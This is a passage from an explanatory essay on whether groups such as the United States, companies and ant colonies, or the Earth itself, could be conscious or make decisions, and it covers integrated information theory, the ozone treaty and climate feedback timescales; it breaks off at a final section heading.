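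Schwitzgebel accepts that a large quantity of information is not enough, since a huge download would not be conscious. The information also has to serve some coordinated activity, and he thinks it does in the United States. The United States responded in many ways when Al Qaeda attacked New York. Its army goes around a mountain rather than crashing into it. The country watches for asteroids, counts its people in a census and tells other countries what it thinks of them. He sees no less intelligence in this than in a small mammal.

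He is not sure whether his argument is a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a criterion that excludes it, or a reason to distrust grand theories of mind. He suspects it is some of each. He also thinks nobody is yet entitled to much confidence in materialism.

### Where the critics object

Few people dispute the first step. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires language has to deny that rabbits, dogs and human babies are conscious, and would still have to explain why the official statements of the United States do not count as language.

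Block and the American philosopher John Searle would resist the second step. They hold that consciousness depends on something like human biology, which is why Block doubted that the people of China, linked by radio, would have experiences. Neither insists on neurons, because that would exclude too many possible aliens. Schwitzgebel then asks which feature of neurons matters, and says the only well-developed answers are kinds of organization that the United States has. The British philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness needs fast, closely synchronized signals. If that held for every possible creature, aliens with slower brains would have no experiences, however well they talked.

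Putnam would reject the third step, because he stipulated that a creature in pain cannot have parts that can feel pain on their own. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi also rejects it, and his theory of consciousness gives a reason for Putnam's rule.

Two philosophers wrote to Schwitzgebel with doubts about the fifth step. Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations depend on the conscious states of others, much as a column of mercury stands for a temperature only because people use it as a thermometer. Schwitzgebel answers that citizens are parts of the United States, not outside users of it. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities come mostly from the abilities of individual people and only slightly from the links among them. In an extreme case, two little people in a mammoth's hump would steer it by talking to each other, and the mammoth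 would plausibly have no experiences of its own.

Schwitzgebel replies to Chalmers that a rabbit's visual system may do most of the processing needed to spot a snake before the rest of the brain is involved, and that the United States has some 300 million people in constant contact, not two. The rabbit example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the parts of a conscious system can never do most of the processing. It is less convincing when applied to the United States, because a citizen is far cleverer than a rabbit's visual system, and it is hard to say how much the links among citizens add.

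Dennett did not reject any single step of Schwitzgebel's argument, but he thought that calling the United States conscious was more misleading than false, because the country is so unlike a person. Schwitzgebel thinks the claim need not mislead, because a person can call the country conscious without claiming to know what it feels like for a country to enforce an embargo.

### Kammerer's principle

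François Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, looks for a principle that rules out consciousness in the United States but not in the antheads. His principle applies to a whole with the kind of organization that normally makes a thing conscious. Such a whole is not conscious if at least one of its parts can do its job only by having conscious thoughts about the whole, and the whole would lose that organization if no part did a job of that kind.

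The principle is appealing in the case of a car and its driver. The pair avoids obstacles and finds its way home because the driver is thinking about where the car is going, and nobody supposes that the pair has a mind in addition to the driver's. An ambassador likewise needs some idea of the United States to speak for it. An insect in an anthead has no idea of the mammoth it is part of, so the principle allows antheads to be conscious. It would not exclude an ant colony either, unless ants have conscious thoughts about their colony and need them for their work.

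One of the three objections in Schwitzgebel (2016), *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, is that the principle leaves room for other conscious groups, whose members could play their parts without thinking about the group. It might not even rule out the United States. Schwitzgebel uses that name for the people together with their computers, household goods and perhaps the air between them, and it isn't clear that anyone thinking about the country has that whole collection in mind.

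His second objection is a story about Leo, who belongs to a conscious group and manages its video feeds from a stretch of the Tonga Trench. On Monday Leo knows nothing of the group. On Tuesday he learns about it but carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and almost stops, continuing only because he does not want the group to lose its view of the trench. His thought about the group is now necessary for his work, so under Kammerer's principle the group goes blind there. On Thursday he cheers up and the group's sight returns. The feeds and the group's behavior stay the same all week.

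Kammerer could say that motives do not count, since Leo had done the job on Monday without thinking of the group. But if "necessary" is read that strictly, the principle may exclude nothing, because Kammerer allows that a complex system can play a person's part without being conscious. In that case, no part strictly requires conscious thoughts.

The last objection concerns the reason for having the principle at all. Kammerer says that we should not credit a thing with consciousness when the mental states of others already explain what it does. Schwitzgebel replies that a general rule of this sort would also count against human consciousness, because cells explain what people do, and against the existence of baseballs, because particles explain why the window broke. A rule for groups alone looks designed to get the desired answer. The group explanation is also often simpler. An army may have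 landed on a particular beach because it offered the clearest path to the capital, and an explanation in terms of every general's and private's motives would be much longer.

Kammerer has an answer to part of this, which Rupert also used to argue that companies have no intentions. Each of us knows from our own case that people are conscious, so we can accept human consciousness even if it isn't needed to explain behaviour, but we should accept a country's only if it is. The story of Leo is harder to answer because it does not depend on how Kammerer justifies the principle.

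### Integrated information theory

Tononi's integrated information theory replaces judgements about particular cases with a quantity. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts depend on one another, which Tononi measures with a number called Φ (phi). List uses a simplified version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who does not accept the theory.

To find Φ, divide the system's parts into two groups, A and B. Hold the present state of A fixed, set B at random, and measure how uncertain the next state of A is. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In symbols this is

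EI(B→A) = H(Y_A | X_A)

where X_A is the state of A now, Y_A is its next state and H is the uncertainty. Do the same in the other direction and add the results. Then try every other way of dividing the system, and find the division with the smallest sum for the size of its smaller group. The sum at that weakest division is Φ.

Suppose two lamps each copy the other's last state. A lamp's current state doesn't help predict its own next state, so each direction contributes one bit and Φ is 2. If each lamp instead reversed its own state every second, neither would depend on the other and Φ would be 0.

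Suppose two such pairs are joined by a single link, so that lamp 1 lights only if exactly one of lamps 2 and 3 was lit. The weakest division runs between the pairs, and only one bit crosses it. The four lamps together have a Φ of 1, while each pair alone still has 2.

Tononi adds the exclusion postulate. When one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. In the example, each pair would have a little consciousness and the set of four would have none. Likewise, two people who talk to each other do not make up a third mind.

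Evidence from the brain gives the theory some support. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not seem to produce consciousness, and its wiring appears to integrate much less. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of someone awake, the response is widespread and complicated. When the person loses consciousness, the response stays local or becomes uniform. But this experiment measures how complicated the response is, not Φ, which nobody can calculate for a human brain. Aaronson has also described a possible machine that would have a very high Φ while doing only mechanical arithmetic. List therefore relies on a weaker claim, that a system needs a high Φ to be very conscious but may also need other things.

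Tononi defends the exclusion rule on the grounds that it avoids positing unnecessary minds. Schwitzgebel objects that it would have absurd results. An election with enough voters and enough questions on the ballot could in principle have a higher Φ than a human brain. Under the rule, every voter would then lose consciousness, and because the threshold is sharp, a single postal vote could cause this. The voters would still behave normally and say they were conscious.

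### Whether groups are integrated enough

List argues that group agents feel little or nothing because their Φ is low. He doesn't calculate it for any group, but he gives three reasons. A company's departments depend far more on their own members than on each other, so the company has a weak division, as the four lamps do. Its board would also work fairly well if one member voted at random. And most of the thinking in a group goes on inside people's heads, as Chalmers also suggested.

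Suppose a board of nine decides by majority, and eight of the directors each vote for the better option 80 per cent of the time. The ninth, who tosses a coin, affects the outcome only when the others split four against four, which happens in about 5 per cent of votes. List concludes that a typical group's Φ would not approach that of a rat or a mouse. Even if it did, the group would still not be conscious under the exclusion rule as long as its members had higher Φ.

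The philosopher Max Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent* (2021), thinks List has described only some groups. A human resources department can ignore public relations, but football players moving the ball up the field have to respond to one another constantly. If one partner in a tennis doubles pair started moving at random, the other would have to cover the whole court. Long-term couples often rely on each other to remember things, so part of what they know lies in how they consult each other.

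These examples show that some groups have a Φ well above zero, but not that it comes anywhere near a small mammal's. Tennis partners exchange glances and shouts, while the two halves of each player's brain exchange far more information. Kramer admits that links between people are noisier and slower than links inside a head. Kramer also counts only information that bears on the group's task, but Φ, as List defines it, covers every change in the parts, whether or not it bears on the task. List allows that a science-fiction group could be highly integrated, so the two disagree mainly about how close real groups come to that.

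Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch defend the exclusion rule by saying that every experience is definite: it contains what it contains, no more and no less. Kramer agrees, but sees no reason a group's experience could not be just as definite as a member's.

If groups have experiences, Kramer expects those experiences to come and go with the group's work, so a company would be unconscious outside office hours. A platoon might see and hear, because its soldiers have to share what they see and hear, but it probably wouldn't feel anything by touch. If one soldier heard a bang and another heard silence, the platoon would probably hear the bang, since its safety depends on noticing such sounds.

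It is hard to see how separate points of view could combine into one. The philosopher Sam Coleman imagines one subject who sees only red and another who sees only blue. He argues that seeing only red excludes seeing blue, so no larger subject could have both experiences unchanged. Kramer replies that a member's experience could change in becoming part of the group's experience while staying the same for the member.

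### The ant colony as a test

Most of these arguments use a theory of consciousness to judge a group. *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness*, by the biologists Daniel Friedman and Eirik Søvik (2019), proposes using a familiar group to test the theories, because none is reliable enough to apply to unfamiliar systems. Friedman and Søvik choose ant colonies because biologists have studied them for so long and can divide or drug them in experiments that would be unethical on brains. They take no side on whether colonies are conscious.

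| What the theory requires | What is known of colonies | Is a colony conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain brain regions or nerve circuits | They have no brain in common | No |
| Coordinated rhythms of activity | Their ants have them, over periods from seconds to seasons | Possibly |
| A unified sense of the space around oneself | They forage efficiently over their ground, and spatial illusions can fool them | Tentatively, yes |
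| Moods that affect reactions to an ambiguous signal | Nobody has tested this | Unknown |
| A high Φ | Their ants exchange a lot of information, but nobody has calculated Φ | Probably, according to Friedman and Søvik |
| Planning, weighing alternatives, and telling one's own effects from those of others | They plan for months ahead and adjust to neighbouring colonies, but may not weigh alternatives | Possibly |

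The test is most useful where it forces a theorist to say what a requirement means. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, who proposed the theory about a sense of space, think that insects probably have experiences but that box jellyfish do not, because their nervous systems have no centre where information comes together. An ant colony has no such centre either. But no single neuron in a human brain holds all of the brain's information, so Friedman and Søvik ask what counts as a centre and why having one matters.

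When bees that have had a fright avoid an ambiguous smell, some researchers call them pessimistic and argue that anyone who takes such behaviour as a sign of anxiety in dogs or rats must do the same for bees. Friedman and Søvik apply the same reasoning to colonies, and propose testing a colony's mood by, for example, shaking the nest before giving an ambiguous signal. A critic might say that the shaking affects only individual ants, but caffeine directly affects only some of a person's cells, and we still say it affects the person.

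Their use of integrated information theory is less convincing. They expect a connected colony to have a higher Φ than the same ants kept apart, and infer that the colony would be the conscious system. But the exclusion rule requires comparing the colony with a single ant's brain. Linking the two pairs of lamps also raises the Φ of the four, yet each pair still has a higher Φ than the four together. An ant's brain has a great many connections in a tiny space, while ants influence one another by touch and scent, so the brain may well have a higher Φ than the colony, and the ant would then be the conscious system.

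The last theory in the table is Friston's. In an interview he said that colonies plan far ahead but that it was unclear whether they consider alternatives. Friedman and Søvik suggest that a colony might do so when contacts between ants stimulate foraging as if the colony were hungrier than it is.

They conclude that either ant colonies are conscious or current theories are inadequate and contradict one another. The theories do contradict one another, but the comparison with a scale has a weakness, because people check a scale with an object of known weight and nobody knows whether a colony is conscious. The case of colonies can therefore show that a theorist applies a requirement to bees and not to colonies without giving a reason, but it cannot show which theory is true.

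### Conscious ants in a conscious colony

Even if a colony met some theory's requirements for consciousness, under Tononi's rule the colony and its ants could not both be conscious. In *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that one being conscious would not prevent the other from being conscious, without claiming that either is.

Roelofs answers the argument from economy by pointing out that a table does nothing beyond what its legs and top do together, yet hardly anyone thinks it extravagant to believe in tables. A coffee mug is also trillions of atoms, and the two descriptions are compatible. Roelofs adds that it would be implausible and unfriendly to decide, as soon as we found out about the insects, that the antheads had never felt anything.

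Tononi also argues from the fact that, however hard he tries, he cannot become conscious of what the language-processing parts of his brain are doing when he understands a sentence. But this does not show that nothing conscious happens in those parts. Roelofs thinks the argument assumes that a conscious whole would have to include its parts' experiences in its own, as if a colony could introspect and find what each ant was feeling. A person with a conscious parasite would be a counterexample, since neither would share the other's experiences.

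Roelofs suspects that people reject minds within minds because they find it strange that one mind could consist entirely of others. Roelofs also defends this separate claim in *Combining Minds* (2019), but someone could doubt it and still accept that conscious ants might live in a conscious colony.

*As colônias de formigas são conscientes?* ("Are Ant Colonies Conscious?"), edited by Fonseca and Cichoski (2025), is a Brazilian collection of essays. In it Roelofs supposes that colonies are conscious and asks what their experience would be like. Anderson Fonseca thinks that whether a colony is conscious depends on how closely its members are integrated, both physically and in their experiences. Aryel Goes locates a colony's consciousness in the experiences of its workers, which together let the colony recognize and keep out disease. José Carlos Camillo is more doubtful. He argues that psychologists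 have shown through repeatable experiments that collective memory is real, but that nobody has yet done the same for collective consciousness.

Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson, in the same collection, question whether minds always come in whole numbers. They imagine a computer that controls many robots. When a robot passes information to the computer, there may be no fact about whether one mind is examining itself or two minds are talking. In that case there would be no definite number of minds, which is awkward for Tononi's rule because it requires a sharp boundary around each mind.

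### Rights and responsibilities

List draws a moral conclusion from his estimate of Φ. He and Pettit had argued that companies should answer for what they do, such as an oil spill, but should not have the same rights as people. Critics asked what justified the difference, since List and Pettit define agency the same way for both. List answers that only a being capable of experience matters morally in its own right, so companies should have rights only where those rights benefit individuals. He applies this to *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court extended some free speech rights to corporations, arguing that corporations should not have such a right if it does not serve individuals.

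Kramer discusses the philosopher Baddorf, who thinks that a group without consciousness has no mind and so cannot be accountable. If so, List's companies would have no responsibility, and only those rights that serve individuals. Kramer accepts the link between consciousness and accountability, and this is one reason Kramer wants to show that groups could be conscious. But Kramer adds that a very faint consciousness might not be enough to make a group accountable.

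Schwitzgebel asks whether, if the United States is conscious, Exxon-Mobil or an aircraft carrier is too, and whether such things would have rights. He says he does not know, and that the moral implications worry him.

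## How long colonies, societies and planets take to decide

The Earth's responses take years or millennia because they are carried by the ocean, rock, living things and governments. All of these are much slower than light, which could cross the planet in less than a twentieth of a second. If consciousness needs fast, closely synchronized signals, as Andy Clark suggests, then these slow carriers seem to count against a conscious planet more than its size does.

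### Signals across a planet

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, has studied how physics limits very large computers, including imaginary ones the size of planets, which enthusiasts call Jupiter brains. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he considers a sphere of radius R in which signals travel at the speed of light, c. The longest possible delay, between opposite sides, is

2R/c

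and the average delay between two points picked at random inside the sphere is

36R/35c

The Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres, so a signal travelling in a straight line at the speed of light would take at most about 42 milliseconds to get from one point in the planet to another, and about 22 on average. Delays inside a human brain range from a few milliseconds to about 100.

These figures assume that signals travel straight through the Earth. Real messages go around the surface, and light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A message to the far side of the world, 20,000 kilometres away, therefore takes at least 100 milliseconds, which is at the top of the brain's range.

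Whether a delay matters depends on how much the parts of a system could do while they wait. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures this with a ratio:

delay ratio = length / (signal speed × time for one step)

A brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second per step. Its delay ratio, the time a signal takes to cross it divided by the time one step takes, is therefore 0.1/(100 × 0.001) = 1. Sandberg estimated the Internet's ratio at about 3. He also estimated that a mind working at human speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. The Earth is less than 13,000 kilometres across.

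Governments have a tiny delay ratio. The countries in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, meet once a year. If a year counts as one step and a message takes a tenth of a second, their delay ratio is about three billionths. Treaties take a long time because governments wait for evidence, elections and each other's consent, so faster cables would not speed them up.

Other carriers, such as air and seawater, are themselves slow. Carbon dioxide released in Europe takes about a year to spread through the air of the southern hemisphere.

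Size can also slow a system down through heat. A ball that gives off q watts per cubic metre, and cools only by radiating from its surface, stays at or below a temperature T if its radius is no more than

R = 3σT⁴/q

where σ is a constant of physics. The limit exists because a ball's volume, which makes the heat, grows faster than its surface, which sheds it. Brain tissue gives off about 14,300 watts per cubic metre. At body temperature the largest such ball would have a radius of about 11 centimetres, and even at 3,600 kelvin, where ordinary matter melts, it would reach only 2 kilometres. A larger ball has to run more slowly. In one of Sandberg's examples, running the components at 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold and raises the largest radius from 470 metres to 470 kilometres.

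A planet packed solid with processors would have to run slowly to avoid overheating. The Earth's living things and machines don't have this problem because they form a thin layer on the surface, where they lose heat easily.

### The ozone layer

The best-documented case of countries deciding together about the whole planet began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere. Sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light.

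In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. In March 1985 a group of countries agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research, but not to cut production. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. In 1990 countries agreed to stop using them altogether.

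The world took 13 years to get from the 1974 warning about CFCs to a treaty. That figure depends on which events count as the signal and the commitment. Counting from the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole gives a little over two years, and counting from 1974 to the agreement to end CFC use altogether gives 16. An observer can time a bee swarm's quorum to within minutes, but treaties are harder to time because they often commit countries in stages.

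The ozone layer has taken much longer to respond than the countries took to decide. CFC-12, one of the main gases that destroy ozone, has a relaxation time of about 100 years in the air. If all emissions had stopped on the day of the treaty, about two-thirds of the CFC-12 in the air that day would still be there. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the level of ozone-destroying chemicals over the Antarctic peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third relative to its level before the hole appeared.

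The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment, due at the end of the year according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), may revise these dates. If the Antarctic date holds, recovery there will have taken 79 years from the signing of the treaty, six times as long as countries took to agree on it.

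The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the Montreal Protocol is working. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over the continent, and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. A NASA scientist estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

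According to NOAA's summary, the 2022 assessment found only limited evidence, with low confidence, of ozone recovery outside the Antarctic since 1996. Such evidence builds up slowly, as it does for a hard choice in the drift diffusion model, because a small yearly improvement takes decades to detect amid large swings in the weather. A society that waited to see the ozone recover before judging the treaty would not have decided yet.

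The delay also hides mistakes. The treaty exempted ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up to make other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that both assumptions were wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent of the chemicals now leak. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 per cent had leaked. At current rates, the ozone layer outside the tropics and polar regions could recover 7 years later than it otherwise would (range 6 to 11 years).

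### How Earth scientists detect a feedback

Nobody negotiated the Earth's own responses to change, and there is no treaty date to look up. Earth scientists have to work out the speed of these responses from old temperatures. Arnscheidt and Rothman do this by comparing two simple models. One is the equation behind the relaxation time, in which a feedback pulls the temperature back after random jolts. The other leaves out the feedback:

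dT/dt = aη(t)

This is a random walk, in which the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. A gambler who bets £1 on each toss of a fair coin, for example, is typically about £10 up or down after 100 tosses and about £20 after 400.

With the feedback, the temperature still wanders like this over periods much shorter than the relaxation time τ, because the feedback has not had time to act. Over much longer periods, it keeps returning towards the same value.

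To tell the models apart, Arnscheidt and Rothman take a stretch of the record, split it in half and subtract the average temperature of the first half from that of the second. They repeat this along the whole record to find the typical difference for that length of stretch, then do the same for shorter and longer stretches. If the typical difference is ΔT and the length is Δt, the result often follows a simple rule:

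ΔT ∝ Δt^H

For a random walk, H is ½, so quadrupling the length of a stretch doubles the typical difference between the averages of its two halves. With one stabilizing feedback, H drops to −½ for stretches much longer than τ, because each half includes many returns to the same steady value and the two averages are close. When several feedbacks act at different speeds, H can be anywhere between −½ and ½.

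The method measures the size of changes, so it does not need to identify their causes. Four of the five records come from the shells of foraminifera, which are tiny sea creatures. The mix of oxygen isotopes in these shells depends partly on temperature. The longest records go back 67 million years. The fifth record comes from Antarctic ice cores.

The typical difference in global temperature between two times scaled as the interval between them raised to the power H. H was about ½ for intervals shorter than 4,000 years, close to zero between 4,000 and 400,000 years, and about ½ again for longer intervals, where no feedback dominated. Over the middle range the interval grew 100-fold, so a random walk, which grows with the square root of time, would have made the typical difference ten times larger, but it stayed the same size.

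The last five million years do not fit this pattern. Temperature differences in that period peak at spans of about 30,000 years and shrink quickly over longer spans. Arnscheidt and Rothman attribute this to the repeated growth and melting of ice sheets during the ice ages, and they rely on the older parts of the record instead. That is reasonable, because a cycle makes differences shrink over long spans with or without a feedback.

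They also simulated 200 million years of temperatures with feedbacks acting over 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years and a slow, undamped random walk. The simulation reproduced all three stretches of the real record, so a few partial feedbacks are enough to explain the pattern, though other combinations could produce it too.

### Which feedbacks, and how fast

The method cannot identify the processes responsible, so Arnscheidt and Rothman compared the timing with the known timescales of candidate processes. Ocean mixing is probably the fastest relevant stabilizer. The ocean absorbs heat as the surface warms and releases it as the surface cools, and takes a few thousand years to adjust fully.

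The next is the ocean's store of carbonate, the mineral in shells. Extra carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, which dissolves carbonate on the sea floor. The dissolved carbonate partly neutralizes the acid, and the sea can then absorb more carbon dioxide from the air. This takes about 10,000 years and undoes only part of a disturbance. Plankton sped up the response when they began building shells in the open ocean, about 200 million years ago.

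Rock weathering is slowest, with a relaxation time of 200,000 to 400,000 years in models. Arnscheidt and Rothman also use a rounder figure of about 100,000 years when comparing weathering with their results. With a relaxation time of 300,000 years, weathering removes only about 3 per cent of a disturbance in the first 10,000 years.

Faster processes can stabilize or destabilize the climate. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2025), in *Conditions for instability in the climate–carbon cycle system*, describe one of each. When carbon dioxide rises, plants and the sea take up more of it, which is stabilizing, but the resulting warming is expected to reduce that uptake, which is destabilizing. The climate may not be strongly damped over short periods, even when some feedbacks stabilize it.

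The lack of stability over periods longer than 400,000 years is harder to explain, because rocks keep weathering. Arnscheidt and Rothman suggest that weathering keeps bringing the Earth back to a balance point, but that the point moves. When mountains rise and expose fresh rock, for example, weathering removes carbon dioxide faster at any given temperature, so the climate settles at a cooler level. New kinds of plant can also shift the balance point. Arnscheidt and Rothman cannot rule out an unknown destabilizing feedback as the cause instead.

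A house with a working thermostat would show the same pattern if the dial drifted at random over the years. The room would stay close to the setting each day, but nothing would keep the setting in place. If the Earth's balance point drifts like this, it is hard to call it a goal, because the planet returns to whatever temperature the rocks and plants of the time set.

### A feedback that overshoots

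Weathering alone brings the temperature back to balance gradually, without overshooting. Hülse and Ridgwell, in *Instability in the geological regulation of Earth's climate* (2025), found that adding the burial of organic carbon can cause an overshoot. In their computer model, a large release of carbon dioxide warms the planet and eventually leaves it colder than before.

In *Carbon cycle flaw can plunge Earth into an ice age*, Bernstein (2025) explains that warmth washes more phosphorus from the land into the sea, where it feeds plankton. The plankton take up carbon dioxide, and when they die, some sink and carry the carbon to the sea floor. Their decay also uses up oxygen, and when the water is short of oxygen, phosphorus returns to it from the sediment instead of staying buried. This feeds more plankton, so the sea goes on burying carbon at a high rate.

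Two equations, much simpler than the model itself, show why a delay of this kind leads to an overshoot. Let W be the warming above the starting temperature and Q the extra phosphorus in the sea:

dW/dt = −aQ

dQ/dt = bW − rQ

In the first line, extra phosphorus cools the planet at a rate set by a. In the second, warmth adds phosphorus at a rate set by b, and burial removes it at a rate set by r. If r² is less than 4ab, burial is too slow to bring Q to zero by the time W reaches zero, so the cooling continues past the starting point.

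Suppose a and b are both 1 and the planet starts 5 degrees warmer than normal. If r is 2, it cools to its normal temperature without going below it. If r is 1, it goes 0.8 degrees below. If r is 0.5 because the sea is short of oxygen, which keeps phosphorus in the water for longer, it goes 2.2 degrees below.

The cooling can be much greater in the full model. UC Riverside's *How Earth’s ‘thermostat’ can malfunction, flipping global warming into ice-age level cooling* (2025) reports overcooling of more than 6 degrees in some scenarios. The size depends on the phosphorus cycle and on how carbon removal was split between weathering and carbon burial before the disturbance. The instability is strongest when the sea has an intermediate amount of oxygen. Hülse and Ridgwell think it may help explain the timing of past ice ages.

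The atmosphere now holds more oxygen than it did in the distant past, which weakens the loop, so the model predicts a milder overshoot after today's warming. That overshoot could still bring the next ice age forward. Ridgwell doubts that it matters much whether the ice age is 50,000 or 200,000 years away, because the cooling will come too late to help anyone alive now.

He compares the Earth to a house where the thermostat may be in a different room from the air conditioner. The comparison illustrates the delay, but it implies that someone has set a target. In the model, plankton keep growing on phosphorus that an earlier, warmer climate delivered, and nothing in the loop anticipates the temperature that will result. A person adjusting an unfamiliar shower can overshoot too, but can learn to turn the tap back early.

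### Four billion years in relaxation times

Life has existed on Earth for about 4 billion years, long enough for 10,000 weathering relaxation times of 400,000 years, or 20,000 of 200,000 years. A person making one choice every second would make that many in three to six hours.

If the Earth made one decision per relaxation time, it would have made roughly 10,000 since life began. This overstates the planet's speed, because a relaxation time is not a decision time. Our species, at about 300,000 years old, has existed for roughly one relaxation time, and the 200 years or so of industrial warming are less than a thousandth of one.

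Weathering therefore works too slowly to correct industrial warming in time to matter to the people causing it. With a relaxation time of 300,000 years, it would have removed about 0.07 per cent of the disturbance after 200 years. Carbonate in the sea would have removed about 2 per cent of the part it can remove. Any correction within a few generations has to come from changes in emissions, uptake by plants and the upper ocean, or technology that removes carbon dioxide.

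### When warming outruns a population

The ratio γ, which Frank and colleagues use to describe the danger to a young civilization, compares two of these speeds, and each can be worked out from the terms of the ratio. If each person adds P of carbon dioxide in a year, as a fraction of a doubling, a full population of N people warms the planet by S × P × N a year, where S is the climate's sensitivity. The civilization then uses up its tolerable warming, ΔT, in

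t_climate = ΔT / (S P N)

The population has its own time scale, which is the inverse of B, the birth rate it would have without technology:

t_growth = 1/B

Dividing the second by the first gives

γ = t_growth / t_climate = S P N / (B ΔT)

Suppose B is 4 per cent a year, so t_growth is 25 years, and the civilization can tolerate 2 degrees of warming. If at full size it would warm the planet by 0.1 degrees a year, it would reach that limit in 20 years, and γ is 25/20 = 1.25. If each person emitted half as much, it would reach the limit in 40 years and γ would be about 0.6.

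A value above 1 is dangerous because the population in the model adjusts only through births and deaths, which change its size over a time of about 1/B. If the planet passes the limit sooner than that, the population is still large and still emitting as the death rate rises. This resembles the overshoot in the sea, where plankton kept cooling a planet that was no longer warm. The population then falls steeply within a few generations, and Frank and colleagues doubt that a complex technological civilization could survive if the fall were large and fast enough.

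They place today's civilization above 1. The Earth has recently been warming by about 0.025 degrees a year, a quarter of the rate in the example, so whether the real Earth's value is above 1 depends on how large the population and its emissions could become and how much warming people can tolerate.

The ratio also leaves out decisions, since nobody in the model measures the temperature and agrees to emit less. A society that can do so should compare t_climate with the time it needs to decide plus the time its response needs to take effect. In the ozone case, countries took 13 years to agree, and the chemicals over the Antarctic kept increasing for about another 13. A civilization that also took about 26 years would be too late in the first version of the example, where the limit is 20 years, but not in the second, where it is 40. Cutting emissions early reduces the warming and also leaves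 more time to decide.

Carbon dioxide is a harder case than CFCs because countries depend far more on fossil fuels than they ever did on CFCs. They agreed on a climate convention in 1992, and more than three decades later each still sets its own targets. Some of the carbon dioxide they emit will stay in the air until reactions with carbonate sediments and rock remove it, so the effects of a late decision will last far longer than the delay.

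### Frank and colleagues' timescales

Frank and colleagues estimate how long a planet takes to change its own condition at different stages. On a planet with a mature biosphere, they estimate that feedbacks take from decades, for plankton that affect the clouds, to millions of years, for microbes whose methane affects the climate. An immature technosphere like ours has its effects over decades to a century. A mature technosphere might restore the planet's ozone or limit climate change over decades to a century, make a lifeless planet habitable in up to 1,000 years, defend itself against asteroids over more than 1,000 years, and eventually alter its star over millions of years.

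The list is a reminder that a long-lived civilization would need plans that outlast any government, but it mixes different kinds of duration. The methane figure describes a feedback, while the ozone figure is mostly the time the chemistry takes after people have decided. The asteroid figure reflects how rarely a city-destroying asteroid hits Earth. Once astronomers find one on a collision course, the civilization might have only a few years to act. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it ten months after launch.

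So a listed time of 1,000 years does not necessarily mean that anyone takes that long to decide, and the feedback on a planet without technology may not involve a decision at all.

### Decisions and returns to balance

Two conditions help distinguish a decision from a return to equilibrium. The system must have had at least two possible responses, and it must have committed to one of them at a particular moment or over a short period. A cooling mug of tea meets neither condition. A monkey judging which way dots are moving meets both, as does a swarm choosing between two good nest boxes.

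| System | What carries the signal | Time | Decision or return to balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey judging moving dots | Nerve cells | About a second | Decision: it looks left or right |
| Honey bee swarm choosing a home | Scouts | Up to about three days | Decision: it commits at a quorum |
| Governments acting on CFCs | Scientists and diplomats | 13 years, from 1974 to 1987 | Decision: they adopted a treaty |
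| Ozone over the Antarctic | Chemicals leaving the air | 79 years, from 1987 to about 2066 | Return to balance, after a decision |
| Governments acting on carbon dioxide | Scientists and diplomats | 34 years since the 1992 convention | Partial decision: each country sets its own target |
| Forest regrowing after a fire | Seeds and growing trees | A century or more | Probably a return to balance |
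| Ocean carbonate | Seawater and shells | About 10,000 years | Return to balance |
| Organic carbon burial in the 2025 model | Phosphorus and plankton | Faster than weathering | Return to balance, with an overshoot |
| Rock weathering | Rain, rivers and rock | 200,000 to 400,000 years | Return to balance |

All the clear decisions in the table took 13 years or less. The slower rows record chemistry or growth, except for carbon dioxide, where governments have agreed on an aim but not on a response.

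The forest's return to balance is the least certain. A burned forest may grow back with birch where there used to be pine. But which trees return depends on which seeds survive and on the weather, and ecologists have not found a point at which the forest as a whole commits to one outcome.

Someone who thinks the planet decides could look in the rock record for a similar choice, such as two large releases of carbon that led to different climates. But the different outcomes could come from different starting conditions. In Hülse and Ridgwell's model, the same release can lead to a gentle recovery or to severe cooling, depending on the state of the sea when it happens. To show that the Earth had decided, a geologist would also need to find something in the planet that represented both outcomes before either happened.

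## Whether a very slow system could still be a mind

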